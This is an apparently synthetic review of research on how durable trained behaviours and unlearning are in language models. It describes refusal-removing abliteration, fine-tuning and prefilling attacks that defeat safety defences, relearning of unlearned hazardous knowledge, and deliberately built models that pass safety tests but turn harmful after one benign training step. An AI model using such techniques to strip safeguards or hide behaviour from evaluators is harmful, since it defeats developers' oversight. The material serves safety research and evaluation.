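# Does the Method That Installed or Removed a Behaviour Affect How Durable It Is?

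## What it means for a trained behaviour to last

A large language model acquires its behaviour in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives it command of language and a great deal of knowledge. Post-training, on far less data, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Training often continues after that, when the developer updates the model or someone downloads its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Developers can also remove a behaviour or a body of knowledge from a finished model, by several quite different methods. The durability of a change, whether it installed or removed something, is how much of it remains after further training or under adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to defeat the change.

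Two models can behave alike but differ in how durable that behaviour is. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) compared two language models that passed the same tests for refusing harmful requests. After one training step on harmless data, one model still refused while the other started to answer. The researchers had deliberately trained the fragile model to refuse with its current weights but comply with the weights it would have after one harmless step. They prove that output testing, however extensive, cannot rule out such a model.

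Sabotage of that kind shows that the difference is possible, but not how often it arises in models that nobody sabotaged. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a milder case. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and trained each on a final 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a different kind of text. All six then had the same two-step post-training. After the first step, the copies that had ended on web text and on text about safety were within about a point of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. During the second step, which used ordinary preference data with no attack in it, refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

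A route is the method and training history by which a model came to show a behaviour or stopped showing it. Matched models score about the same on that behaviour, and on general ability, before any further training. Lu and colleagues' two matched copies had different histories but were trained with the same methods. It is harder to find out whether a difference in method has a similar effect, mostly because few experiments give the same later training to models trained with different methods.

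### What each route changes

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those responses. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), the loss usually covers only the response. A person or another model usually wrote the examples, so SFT can pull a model towards text that it would hardly ever have produced itself. The developer can update every weight, or freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which takes far fewer computing resources.

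Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then has the language model write its own responses and reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning does not need human preferences when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy data.

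Weight editing skips this kind of training. In the method described in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), researchers run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that don't, average the internal activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Directional ablation, also known as abliteration, projects that direction out of the weight matrices that write into the model's running internal state, so they can no longer write along it. The usual target is the direction linked to refusal. Embedded steering is the broader practice of permanently writing a change along such a direction into the weights, and it can weaken or amplify the direction as well as delete it.

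Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without further training. The simplest version averages the weights. Another subtracts a starting model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference to a third model. Merging can transfer a behaviour to a model that was never trained on examples of it.

Unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge or a capability while keeping the rest. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried three methods, each using a set of examples to forget and a set to retain. The first raises the model's error on the forget set. The second pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing. The third acts on internal activations rather than outputs, pushing the activations on the forget set in a random direction.

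Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns from the teacher only what the outputs convey. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had just been through unlearning. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the forgotten material far more slowly.

That result is a good reason to distinguish suppression, which hides a capability that the weights still hold, from removal, which leaves nothing that speeds the capability's return. To tell them apart, researchers can compare the model with an oracle, a model trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. Even an oracle will learn the capability if trained on the right data, so relearning alone doesn't show that the capability was suppressed. Relearning it faster than the oracle does, and Lee and colleagues saw this even in a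 model that they had trained to copy an oracle's outputs almost perfectly. Their language experiment, in which Korean was to be forgotten, used models of 100 million parameters, small enough to make training oracles practical. For a large model, training an oracle means repeating the pretraining. Without an oracle, it is hard to establish that a capability has been removed and isn't just well hidden.

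### Three tests, and why they disagree

Relearning speed is how few training steps or examples it takes to restore a removed behaviour or capability. The tester trains the model on the forgotten material, or something close to it, and tracks its score. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

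To test whether a change survives later fine-tuning, the tester trains the model for some other purpose, such as making it better at chemistry, and measures how much of the change is left. When an installed behaviour fades under such training, the loss is called wash-out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this accidental damage from malicious fine-tuning, where someone trains the model on harmful answers to break its refusals. Malicious fine-tuning is closer to a relearning test, because its data directly target the behaviour.

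Harmless and targeted data can be hard to separate. Glass and colleagues used directional ablation to cut the average refusal rate of five models from 90% to 6%, then fine-tuned them on a common instruction-following dataset. The refusal rate rose back to 61%. They estimate that about 0.1% of the examples in that dataset were refusals, and they attribute the increase largely to them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the proportion of refusals.

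Resistance to adversarial prompts is tested without changing the weights. The attacker looks for an input, such as a role-play or a string of odd characters found by an optimiser, that brings out a hidden capability or gets past a safeguard.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then attacked the resulting models with prompts and with changes to activations or weights. The table gives the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing scores about 0.25, and a score for conversational quality.

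| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Nearly all the knowledge remained after representation rerouting, but anyone testing with prompts alone would have concluded that it was gone. This is probably because a prompt can only elicit what the network computes with its current weights. If unlearning has broken the connection between a question and the stored answer, there may be no wording that retrieves the answer, but a little training can restore the connection because the answer is still stored.

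A behaviour can also withstand fine-tuning but fail under other attacks. Some safeguards are designed to resist fine-tuning, but a defence that hinders gradient descent offers no particular protection against attacks that don't use it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed such safeguards without any training, by directional ablation and by writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. The attack success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

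Still, the tests aren't independent. Across Che and colleagues' unlearned models, the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks, and three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of all eleven attacks. A result on one test is therefore some evidence about the others, though the rerouting row in the table shows how misleading it can be in a single case.

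### Measuring what is left

The simplest summary is the preserved fraction, which Glass and colleagues use for their edited models:

preserved fraction = (original score − later score) ÷ (original score − changed score)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. An edit lowers the rate by 80 points, to 10%, and later fine-tuning raises it to 50%. The rate is still 40 points below where it began, so the fraction of the change preserved is 40/80, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that the whole change survived, and 0 means that the model is back where it started. The same formula works for installed behaviours, because both differences change sign and the signs cancel.

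Erosion is the same loss in percentage points, 40 in this example. Lu and colleagues define it as the refusal rate before the later training minus the rate after it. They prefer it to a comparison of final scores, since a model may finish higher only because it started higher. The preserved fraction and the erosion can give different impressions. If an edit cut refusal only from 90% to 70%, and refusal then rose back to 80%, the preserved fraction would also be one half, but the erosion would be 10 points.

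The preserved fraction is unreliable when the original change was small. Glass and colleagues also amplified brevity in their models, including Qwen3-14B, which already gave short answers. The edit cut its average length from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and later SFT brought it back to 26.8. That drift of about ten tokens leaves a preserved fraction of only 0.29. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the edit cut the length from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, the same drift would have been about an eighth of the change. Refusal rates pose a further problem because they are often close to 0 or 100%, which limits how far they can move.

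How durable an edit appears can also depend on what the later score is compared with. SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of requests originally, 4% after ablation and 62% after SFT. Compared with the original score, the edit appears fully reversed, with a preserved fraction of −0.04. But when Glass and colleagues put the unedited model through the same SFT, its refusal rate rose to 79%. By this comparison, the edited model was still 17 points lower, or about 30% of the 56-point gap that ablation had opened. Running this control requires one more training run.

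A curve of the recovered score against the number of training steps measures relearning better than a single number, which leaves out too much. The curve's shape depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and a rate that works for one model may not work for another. Lee and colleagues therefore ran their relearning attacks for 500 steps at several learning rates and reported the highest recovered score at each number of steps, which is the worst case for the defender.

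*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the stopping point of a test matters. It applied six defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The defences varied in strength, and one kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. But many only delayed the increase in harmfulness, and a tester who stopped early would have mistaken that delay for protection.

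### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of methods requires matched starting scores, which some comparisons lack. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make safety-trained models unsafe and then the same six to repair them, trying every pairing on two of the models. But the methods did very different amounts of damage. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a relative of DPO, did the most, and an adapter method called IA3 did hardly any. On Gemma 2, only ORPO worked at all. The repairs therefore began from models that were not equally unsafe, so a small improvement may only mean that the model had little damage to repair.

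Equal scores can mislead as well. If two models refuse every request in a test, one may still be much closer to answering than the other. Harder requests, or a continuous measure in place of a pass rate, would help show the difference. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, used prediction loss for their small models because accuracy was noisy and close to chance. A starting score may also be an artefact of the prompt's format. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested an early release of a model with the TAR defence, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The model scored about 25% on hazardous biology, the level of guessing, but above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers.

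The later training has to be the same too. Glass and colleagues' ablated models kept 31% of the change on average under SFT and 98% under RLHF, but the datasets and settings also differed, and they warn against treating the figures as a comparison of the two methods. Small details of the optimiser can decide the result. One fine-tuning attack on TAR failed on some runs and succeeded on others. It worked consistently after Qi and colleagues lengthened its warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from 30 steps to 100 and let the rate decay afterwards. TAR had been causing very large gradients in the first few steps, which wrecked the attacker's training, and the slower warm-up avoided them.

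Results also vary by chance, so a comparison needs several random seeds. The original evaluation of a defence called RepNoise always presented the attack data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. The original evaluation of TAR, another defence, reported that two attacks failed completely and another partly succeeded. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy.

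A durability test can give every model the same later training, or give each model the training that hurts it most. Using the same training shows what an ordinary user's fine-tuning would do. Looking for the most harmful training is better suited to modelling a determined attacker, and Hossain and colleagues did this by searching over 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack. Results from the two designs shouldn't be ranked together, because they answer different questions.

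The remaining check is on general ability, because a broken model can look durable. TAR has by far the best resistance to weight changes in the table above, but its conversation score is 0.12. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with other tests. A later release of the TAR model solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 74.4% for the model without the defence. Its score on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a check on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. Later training can also damage general ability, so its effects need the same check. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it lowered the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth. Even with that limit, each of the 21 models they tested was highly vulnerable to at least one attack.

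### Objective, data, amount and number of weights

Even if a comparison meets all these conditions and one method proves more durable, it may still be unclear which part of the method was responsible. SFT and DPO differ in their objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and in their data, since DPO needs rejected responses as well as good ones. They usually also differ in how long training runs and how many weights it changes. Several of these vary together in Zhang and colleagues' grid. The four SFT methods are different kinds of adapter, with different numbers of trainable weights, and the two preference methods also see the rejected responses. The study's finding that DPO repaired models best is useful to someone choosing among those six recipes, but it is weaker evidence about preference optimisation in general.

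*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separates such factors in a related problem, how much a model forgets of its older abilities when it learns a new task. Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT even when both reach the same score on the new task. Unlike SFT, it learns from the model's own outputs and from wrong answers as well as right ones, so the paper tests four objectives, one for each combination of these two factors. Training on only the model's own correct answers retained about as much as full reinforcement learning, while training on both right and wrong answers from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the source of the data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and found that SFT forgets little if the model keeps regenerating its training examples during training. Neither paper measures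 how long the newly learned behaviour lasts, so a study of durability could reuse the experimental design but not assume the same result.

Comparisons of durability also need to control for the amount of training data. When Feng and colleagues mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining, the resulting models retained more of what they had learned after later fine-tuning, even though scores beforehand were almost the same. But those models had also had more exposure to the data, which could explain the difference. In a second experiment, every model trained on each example exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Moving examples earlier lowered the score right after post-training but raised it after later fine-tuning, so timing has an effect separate from amount.

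An intervention that trains fewer weights can have a stronger effect than one that trains them all. Two of the attacks on TAR had the same settings, except that one updated every weight and the other trained only a LoRA. In the original evaluation, the full update partly recovered the hazardous knowledge, while the LoRA attack largely broke the defence.

No experiment has yet held all of these things fixed across every route. Glass and colleagues note that they did not compare their ablated models with models that learned the same behaviour through training alone. The ablated models lost 69% of the change on average under SFT, but the experiment doesn't show whether models fine-tuned to stop refusing would have lost more or less.

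## Why two models with the same outputs can change differently under the same training

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates at each step how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, a number that measures the model's error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step therefore depends on the weights and not only on the outputs they produce. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs, so two models can agree on every input and still change differently when trained on the same example.

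### A model with two weights

Suppose two models, A and B, each multiply an input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so the output is w₂w₁x. In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return every input unchanged, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

Each model now takes one training step on the input 1 with the target 0. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.01. Both models output 1, so both have an error of 1. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input times the other weight.

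| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Gradients for w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| w₁ and w₂ after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Output for x = 1 after the step | 0.9801 | 0 |

Model B reaches the target in one step, while model A would need about 50 steps to get even halfway. If the original output stood for an installed behaviour, that behaviour would be durable in A and very fragile in B. For any two weights whose product is 1, the same step gives

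new output = 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²) + η²

where η is the step size. The sum in brackets is 2 for model A and 100.01 for model B, which makes B about fifty times as sensitive. That isn't always an advantage in learning. With a step size of 0.02, B overshoots to an output of almost −1 and is about as wrong as when it started.

Researchers call such rewritings parameter symmetries, and some have tried to exploit them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes teleportation, which looks for weights that have the same loss but train faster. The experiments it covers are limited to simple image classification. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods for large models, also notes that gradients can differ greatly between weight settings with equal loss.

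### Why no test of outputs can certify the next step

In the two-weight model, training scales every output by the same factor. In a larger network, training on one input can change the answer to an unrelated input. Bakman and colleagues prove that rewriting the weights can control this side effect almost completely.

The definitions start from a set of forbidden pairs, each an input and an output the model must not give in response, such as a question about making a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robustly aligned, with respect to some update data, if it still produces none of them after one gradient step of any size on that data. This is a minimal requirement, since a model that fails after one step can't be expected to survive a whole fine-tuning run. Allowing any step size makes the definition stricter, but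 the proof doesn't depend on unusually large steps, because it works for any step size fixed in advance.

The proof concerns two linear layers at the end of a network, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Choose any invertible matrix M, replace W₁ with M⁻¹W₁, and replace W₂ with W₂M. Then

(W₂M)(M⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

and every output is the same as before. Model B comes from model A in just this way, with the number 0.1 as M. The gradients do change, however. After one step on the update data, the output on some other input x₀ is

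new output = old output − η(p + q) + a term that M does not affect

where p depends on the product MMᵀ and q on the inverse of that product. In the two-weight example, p is w₂² and q is w₁². If M squeezes the hidden layer almost flat along one direction, q becomes enormous, and the choice of direction decides whether it is positive or negative. A suitable M can therefore move the new output to any value at all, including a forbidden one.

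The conditions are mild. The hidden layer needs at least two units, and the model must make some error on the update data, because otherwise there is no gradient. The update data and x₀ must also be related closely enough inside the network for a step on one to affect the other, but they must not line up exactly. The proof covers squared error and a single numerical output, and it assumes the rest of the network stays frozen during the step. Bakman and colleagues say it extends to other differentiable losses.

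This is why no test of outputs can certify a model as robust to further training. If a robust model passes a test, its rewritten twin passes too, because it gives the same answer to every question, but the twin produces the forbidden output after one training step. A tester has to examine the weights or the update rule, or carry out the update and test the model again.

A second theorem concerns how many forbidden pairs can stay hidden in a model until a training step releases them. Each pair adds one linear equation that M must satisfy, and a hidden layer with h units supplies h + 1 unknowns. In a summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues put the limit at h − 1 pairs, all released by the same step, which is 4,095 pairs for a layer with 4,096 units. This capacity grows in proportion to the layer's width, and good behaviour before the update does not limit it.

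### Fragile language models built on purpose

A language model is far more complicated than two linear layers, so Bakman and colleagues built their fragile ones by training. They minimised the sum of two losses:

total loss = L(θ; good examples) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); bad examples)

Here θ stands for the model's current weights, and the second loss applies to the weights the model would have after one training step on harmless data. The harmless data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The exact gradient of the second loss involves second derivatives, which require too much computation for a large model, so the researchers left them out.

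The researchers did this in three domains, with Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. For safety, the bad examples were harmful answers. For honesty, they were false answers to trivia questions, which the researchers collected by instructing the model to lie. For privacy, they were facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the Llama results for a step size of 0.0001. Its columns show the share of safe responses on AdvBench (a set of harmful instructions), accuracy on trivia questions, and recovery of the forgotten facts.

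| Model and update | Safe responses | Trivia accuracy | Forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before | 0.975 | 0.588 | 0.000 |
| Original, after one Alpaca step | 0.973 | 0.582 | 0.000 |
| Fragile, before | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| Fragile, after one step on the same Alpaca data | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Fragile, after one step on other Alpaca data | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1.000 |
| Fragile, after one step on Dolly (other instructions) | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
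| Fragile, after one step on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.000 |

After the Alpaca step, the fragile model had low trivia accuracy and also gave plainly false answers to other questions. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a post by Bakman explaining the paper, gives an example in which the updated model answered that a person who has five apples and gives away two has seven left.

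Mathematics data hardly affected the model at this step size, but it did at a larger one. In a fragile Llama built for a step ten times as large, one step on mathematics raised average harmfulness on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. The construction failed for a step one-tenth the size, because the resulting model gave safe responses to only 54% of the harmful instructions even before the update.

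On Alpaca examples that had not been used to build the fragile model, the share of safe responses fell from 0.954 to 0.04 within ten training steps. With further training, it had recovered only to 0.32 by step 200.

To test the prediction about capacity, the researchers trained adapters of different sizes to hide random sequences of tokens. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the step and at least 0.9 afterwards. The number of hidden sequences rose roughly in proportion to the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has. This result supports the theorem better than it supports the paper's conclusion that larger models can hide more, because the experiment varied the number of trainable weights within a single model.

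The table shows that these fragile models do not match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough test might expose one. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone building such a model can add any known test to its good examples.

A more serious limit is that neither the theorem, which chooses M for the purpose, nor the experiments show whether SFT, preference optimisation, ablation or any other ordinary method would produce a fragile model. The paper suggests that milder forms of fragility may occur naturally, such as misalignment that appears after many harmless training steps. In his post, Bakman says he thinks benign training is unlikely to produce models as fragile as the paper's.

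### A difference that nobody designed

Smaller differences can arise without sabotage. For example, Lu and colleagues' copies matched after SFT but then lost refusal at different rates. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled case, though on much simpler tasks. Plasticity means how fast a model learns from further training.

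Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a button-pressing game. Both copies trained on the same answers, in the same order, with the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's fell on answers at random. Both copies then learned a new task by supervised training. Averaged over the first eight steps, the copies with consistent rewards had gained 8.67 percentage points more than the copies with random rewards, and they gained more in all 16 pairs.

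The two copies were not quite matched, because the one with consistent rewards started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Another of Schulz's experiments makes it harder to attribute the later difference between copies to a head start. Each copy chose its own answers in the game, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it chose. On two of the four targets in the later task, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind the other copies, but after four steps they led by 9.66 and 12.21 points.

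To find the source of the advantage, Schulz approximated each copy using its starting outputs and its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the outputs. This approximation predicted the observed advantage well. When Schulz gave both copies the same Jacobian, the predicted advantage almost disappeared, and when he swapped their Jacobians, it reversed. So the copies differed in how a training step changes their outputs, as models A and B do.

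The cause can't be as simple as in the two-weight example, though. Before the new task, Schulz divided the weights leading into each hidden unit by their overall size and multiplied the weights leading out by the same amount. This rescaling doesn't change the outputs, and it would turn model B's weights of 10 and 0.1 into 1 and 1. The advantage remained after the rescaling, and how reward learning produces it is still unexplained.

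In one control, Schulz trained further copies to imitate the reward-trained copies' answers, without using rewards. On the later task, these copies gained 3.35 points more than copies that had done no reward learning, while the reward-trained copies gained 3.81 points more. Most of the benefit therefore came from the answers the model had practised, and at most a little came from the use of rewards. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Schulz trained only part of their weights. In the experiment with self-chosen answers, both groups also reached about the same performance after 16 steps. The experiments measure how quickly a model learns something new, and a model that learns faster need not lose its old behaviours faster.

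### Path dependence

Alignment researchers had argued about a broader version of this question for some years. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asked whether training would produce models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Such a model behaves just like a sincere one during training, so he reasoned about which kind training was more likely to produce. He separately considered the case where the result depends heavily on the path training takes and the case where it doesn't.

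In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. At one extreme, the circuits that a network learns early vary from run to run and are never deleted, so they shape everything that comes later. At the other, different runs produce similar models, and late training often replaces early circuits. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm view on which extreme is closer to the truth.

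If path dependence is high, the way a behaviour was installed or removed should still affect the model after later training. If it is low, models with matching outputs should end up the same after enough later training, and their histories could affect only how quickly that happens.

The evidence for path dependence is mixed. In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed to induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns. They form suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which counts against path dependence. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models that differ only in their random seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and generalise differently to unfamiliar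 data. The result can depend on the level of detail measured, and another commenter on the post guessed that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours.

Robert Kirk argued in the same comments that the answer varies from one training process to another, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk added that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input. His later *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) proposes that two models probably work in similar ways if the loss doesn't rise along a straight line between their weights. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, often fail this test, while fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in its much longer pretraining on more data, pass it. Kirk inferred that fine-tuning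 is path-dependent when pretraining stops well short of convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement. He thought this was true of the largest models of the time but expected fine-tuning to be more consistent in models trained for longer on more data. He presented these ideas as speculation that experiments could test.

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another replied with the example of a small network learning to separate two classes of points. Training it with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then removing the penalty produced a different boundary than never using the penalty. The difference remained after 5,000 more steps. The first commenter accepted that a deliberate intervention can change where a model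 ends up, but did not count this as path dependence because the path hardly matters in ordinary training runs.

The same distinction separates the fragile twins Bakman and colleagues built from the models a developer would get by accident. But choosing a method is also a deliberate intervention, and usually a much bigger one than a penalty applied for 100 steps. Even if repeated runs of one method nearly always produce equivalent models, a model that lost its refusals through ablation could still differ from one that lost them through fine-tuning.

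## Capabilities removed by unlearning, and how fast they return

Unlearning research comes closest to comparing methods that produce the same behaviour. At small scale, researchers can train an oracle model without the data to be forgotten, train other models to copy its outputs, and measure how quickly each model then learns that data.

### Four objectives

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set. Let L_forget(θ) and L_retain(θ) be the cross-entropy of a model with weights θ on the two sets. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct next token, so it is high when the model predicts badly. Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimises

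L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

The minus sign means that training raises the error on the forget set. Without the retain term, the method is plain gradient ascent. Nothing limits how far the error can rise. When Lee and colleagues used GradDiff to make a model forget Korean, the loss on Korean text went from 3.5 to more than 30 at every learning rate they tried. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5. So besides removing knowledge, the method trains the model to give Korean tokens extremely low probabilities.

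Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) has a natural stopping point. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

where L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's predictions on the forget set and uniform guessing. It reaches zero when the model guesses uniformly. In the Korean experiment, MaxEnt left the loss on Korean at 12.4, almost exactly the uniform value, and raised the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99.

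Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the forget set as dispreferred responses that have no preferred partner. It minimises the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))

usually with a retain term added. Here π_θ(x) is the probability that the current model gives to a text x, π_ref(x) is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its gradient as the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2σ(β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x))). This multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 1, it has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable than before. NPO therefore eases off on text that the model has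 already stopped producing, while gradient ascent keeps pushing.

For each token t in the forget set, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) adds

‖h_t − c·u‖²

to the loss, where h_t is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far along it the activation should go. A retain term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. The layers above the chosen one then receive a signal unrelated to what the text was about, although training need not have altered anything they had stored.

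### What the training changes inside the model

Two studies examined the internals of unlearned models to find out why forgotten material returns so easily. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set about cyberattacks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few leading directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along those directions, and retraining on forgotten material then reversed that movement, often by more than 90%. The activations moved less along the minor directions, but a much larger share of that movement survived retraining. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with the unlearning methods NPO and RMU, and when they trained a LoRA instead of all the weights.

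They explain the pattern with a simplified model of training, in which the fraction of the change reversed along direction k after T steps of relearning is

recovered fraction ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, undoing the same fraction of the change takes a hundred times as many steps. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting weights, and assumes that the relearning data vary along the same directions as the forget set. The unlearning loss doesn't appear in the formula at all. If the formula is right, two methods will differ in durability only to the extent that they put their changes in different places.

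In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron supports or opposes the correct answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation, so a positive product means support and a negative one means opposition. Erasing knowledge should shrink the supporting contributions. In most of the models they tested, the opposing contributions grew by much more than the supporting ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons".

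A further test supports their reading. They converted activations from the middle of a model unlearned with GradDiff directly into word predictions, then checked whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, this should happen half the time, but in layers 18 to 27 it happened only about 20% of the time. A model can't be wrong that consistently unless something in it still distinguishes the right answer from the others.

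### The same outputs from different starting weights

In their oracle-matching experiment, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when unlearning is perfect as far as anyone can tell from the model's outputs. One of their two tasks was to make a model lose Korean but keep English. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of each language, and an oracle with the same architecture on the same English tokens alone.

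The arithmetic task used models with 300 million parameters. The goal was for them to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The problems used small whole numbers and were written as equations or word problems. The reference model trained for 1,000 steps on all four operations mixed with English text. The oracle's training data had more English text in place of multiplication and division.

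Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate each oracle by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions and the oracle's. The training text included the forget material, so the students also learned to copy the oracle's predictions on Korean text, a language the oracle had not learned. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. In both tasks the divergence fell almost to zero for both students.

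That left three models with nearly the same behaviour: the oracle, the student that once had the removed capability, and the student that never had it. Each went through 500 steps of relearning, on either about 8 million tokens of Korean or about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. The researchers repeated this at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and measured performance every five steps.

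The student that started from the reference weights recovered the forgotten ability much faster than the other two models at every learning rate, including the best one for the attacker. The student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The two students had the same teacher and training objective, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Training the first student to match the oracle's outputs had not removed whatever the reference model had stored.

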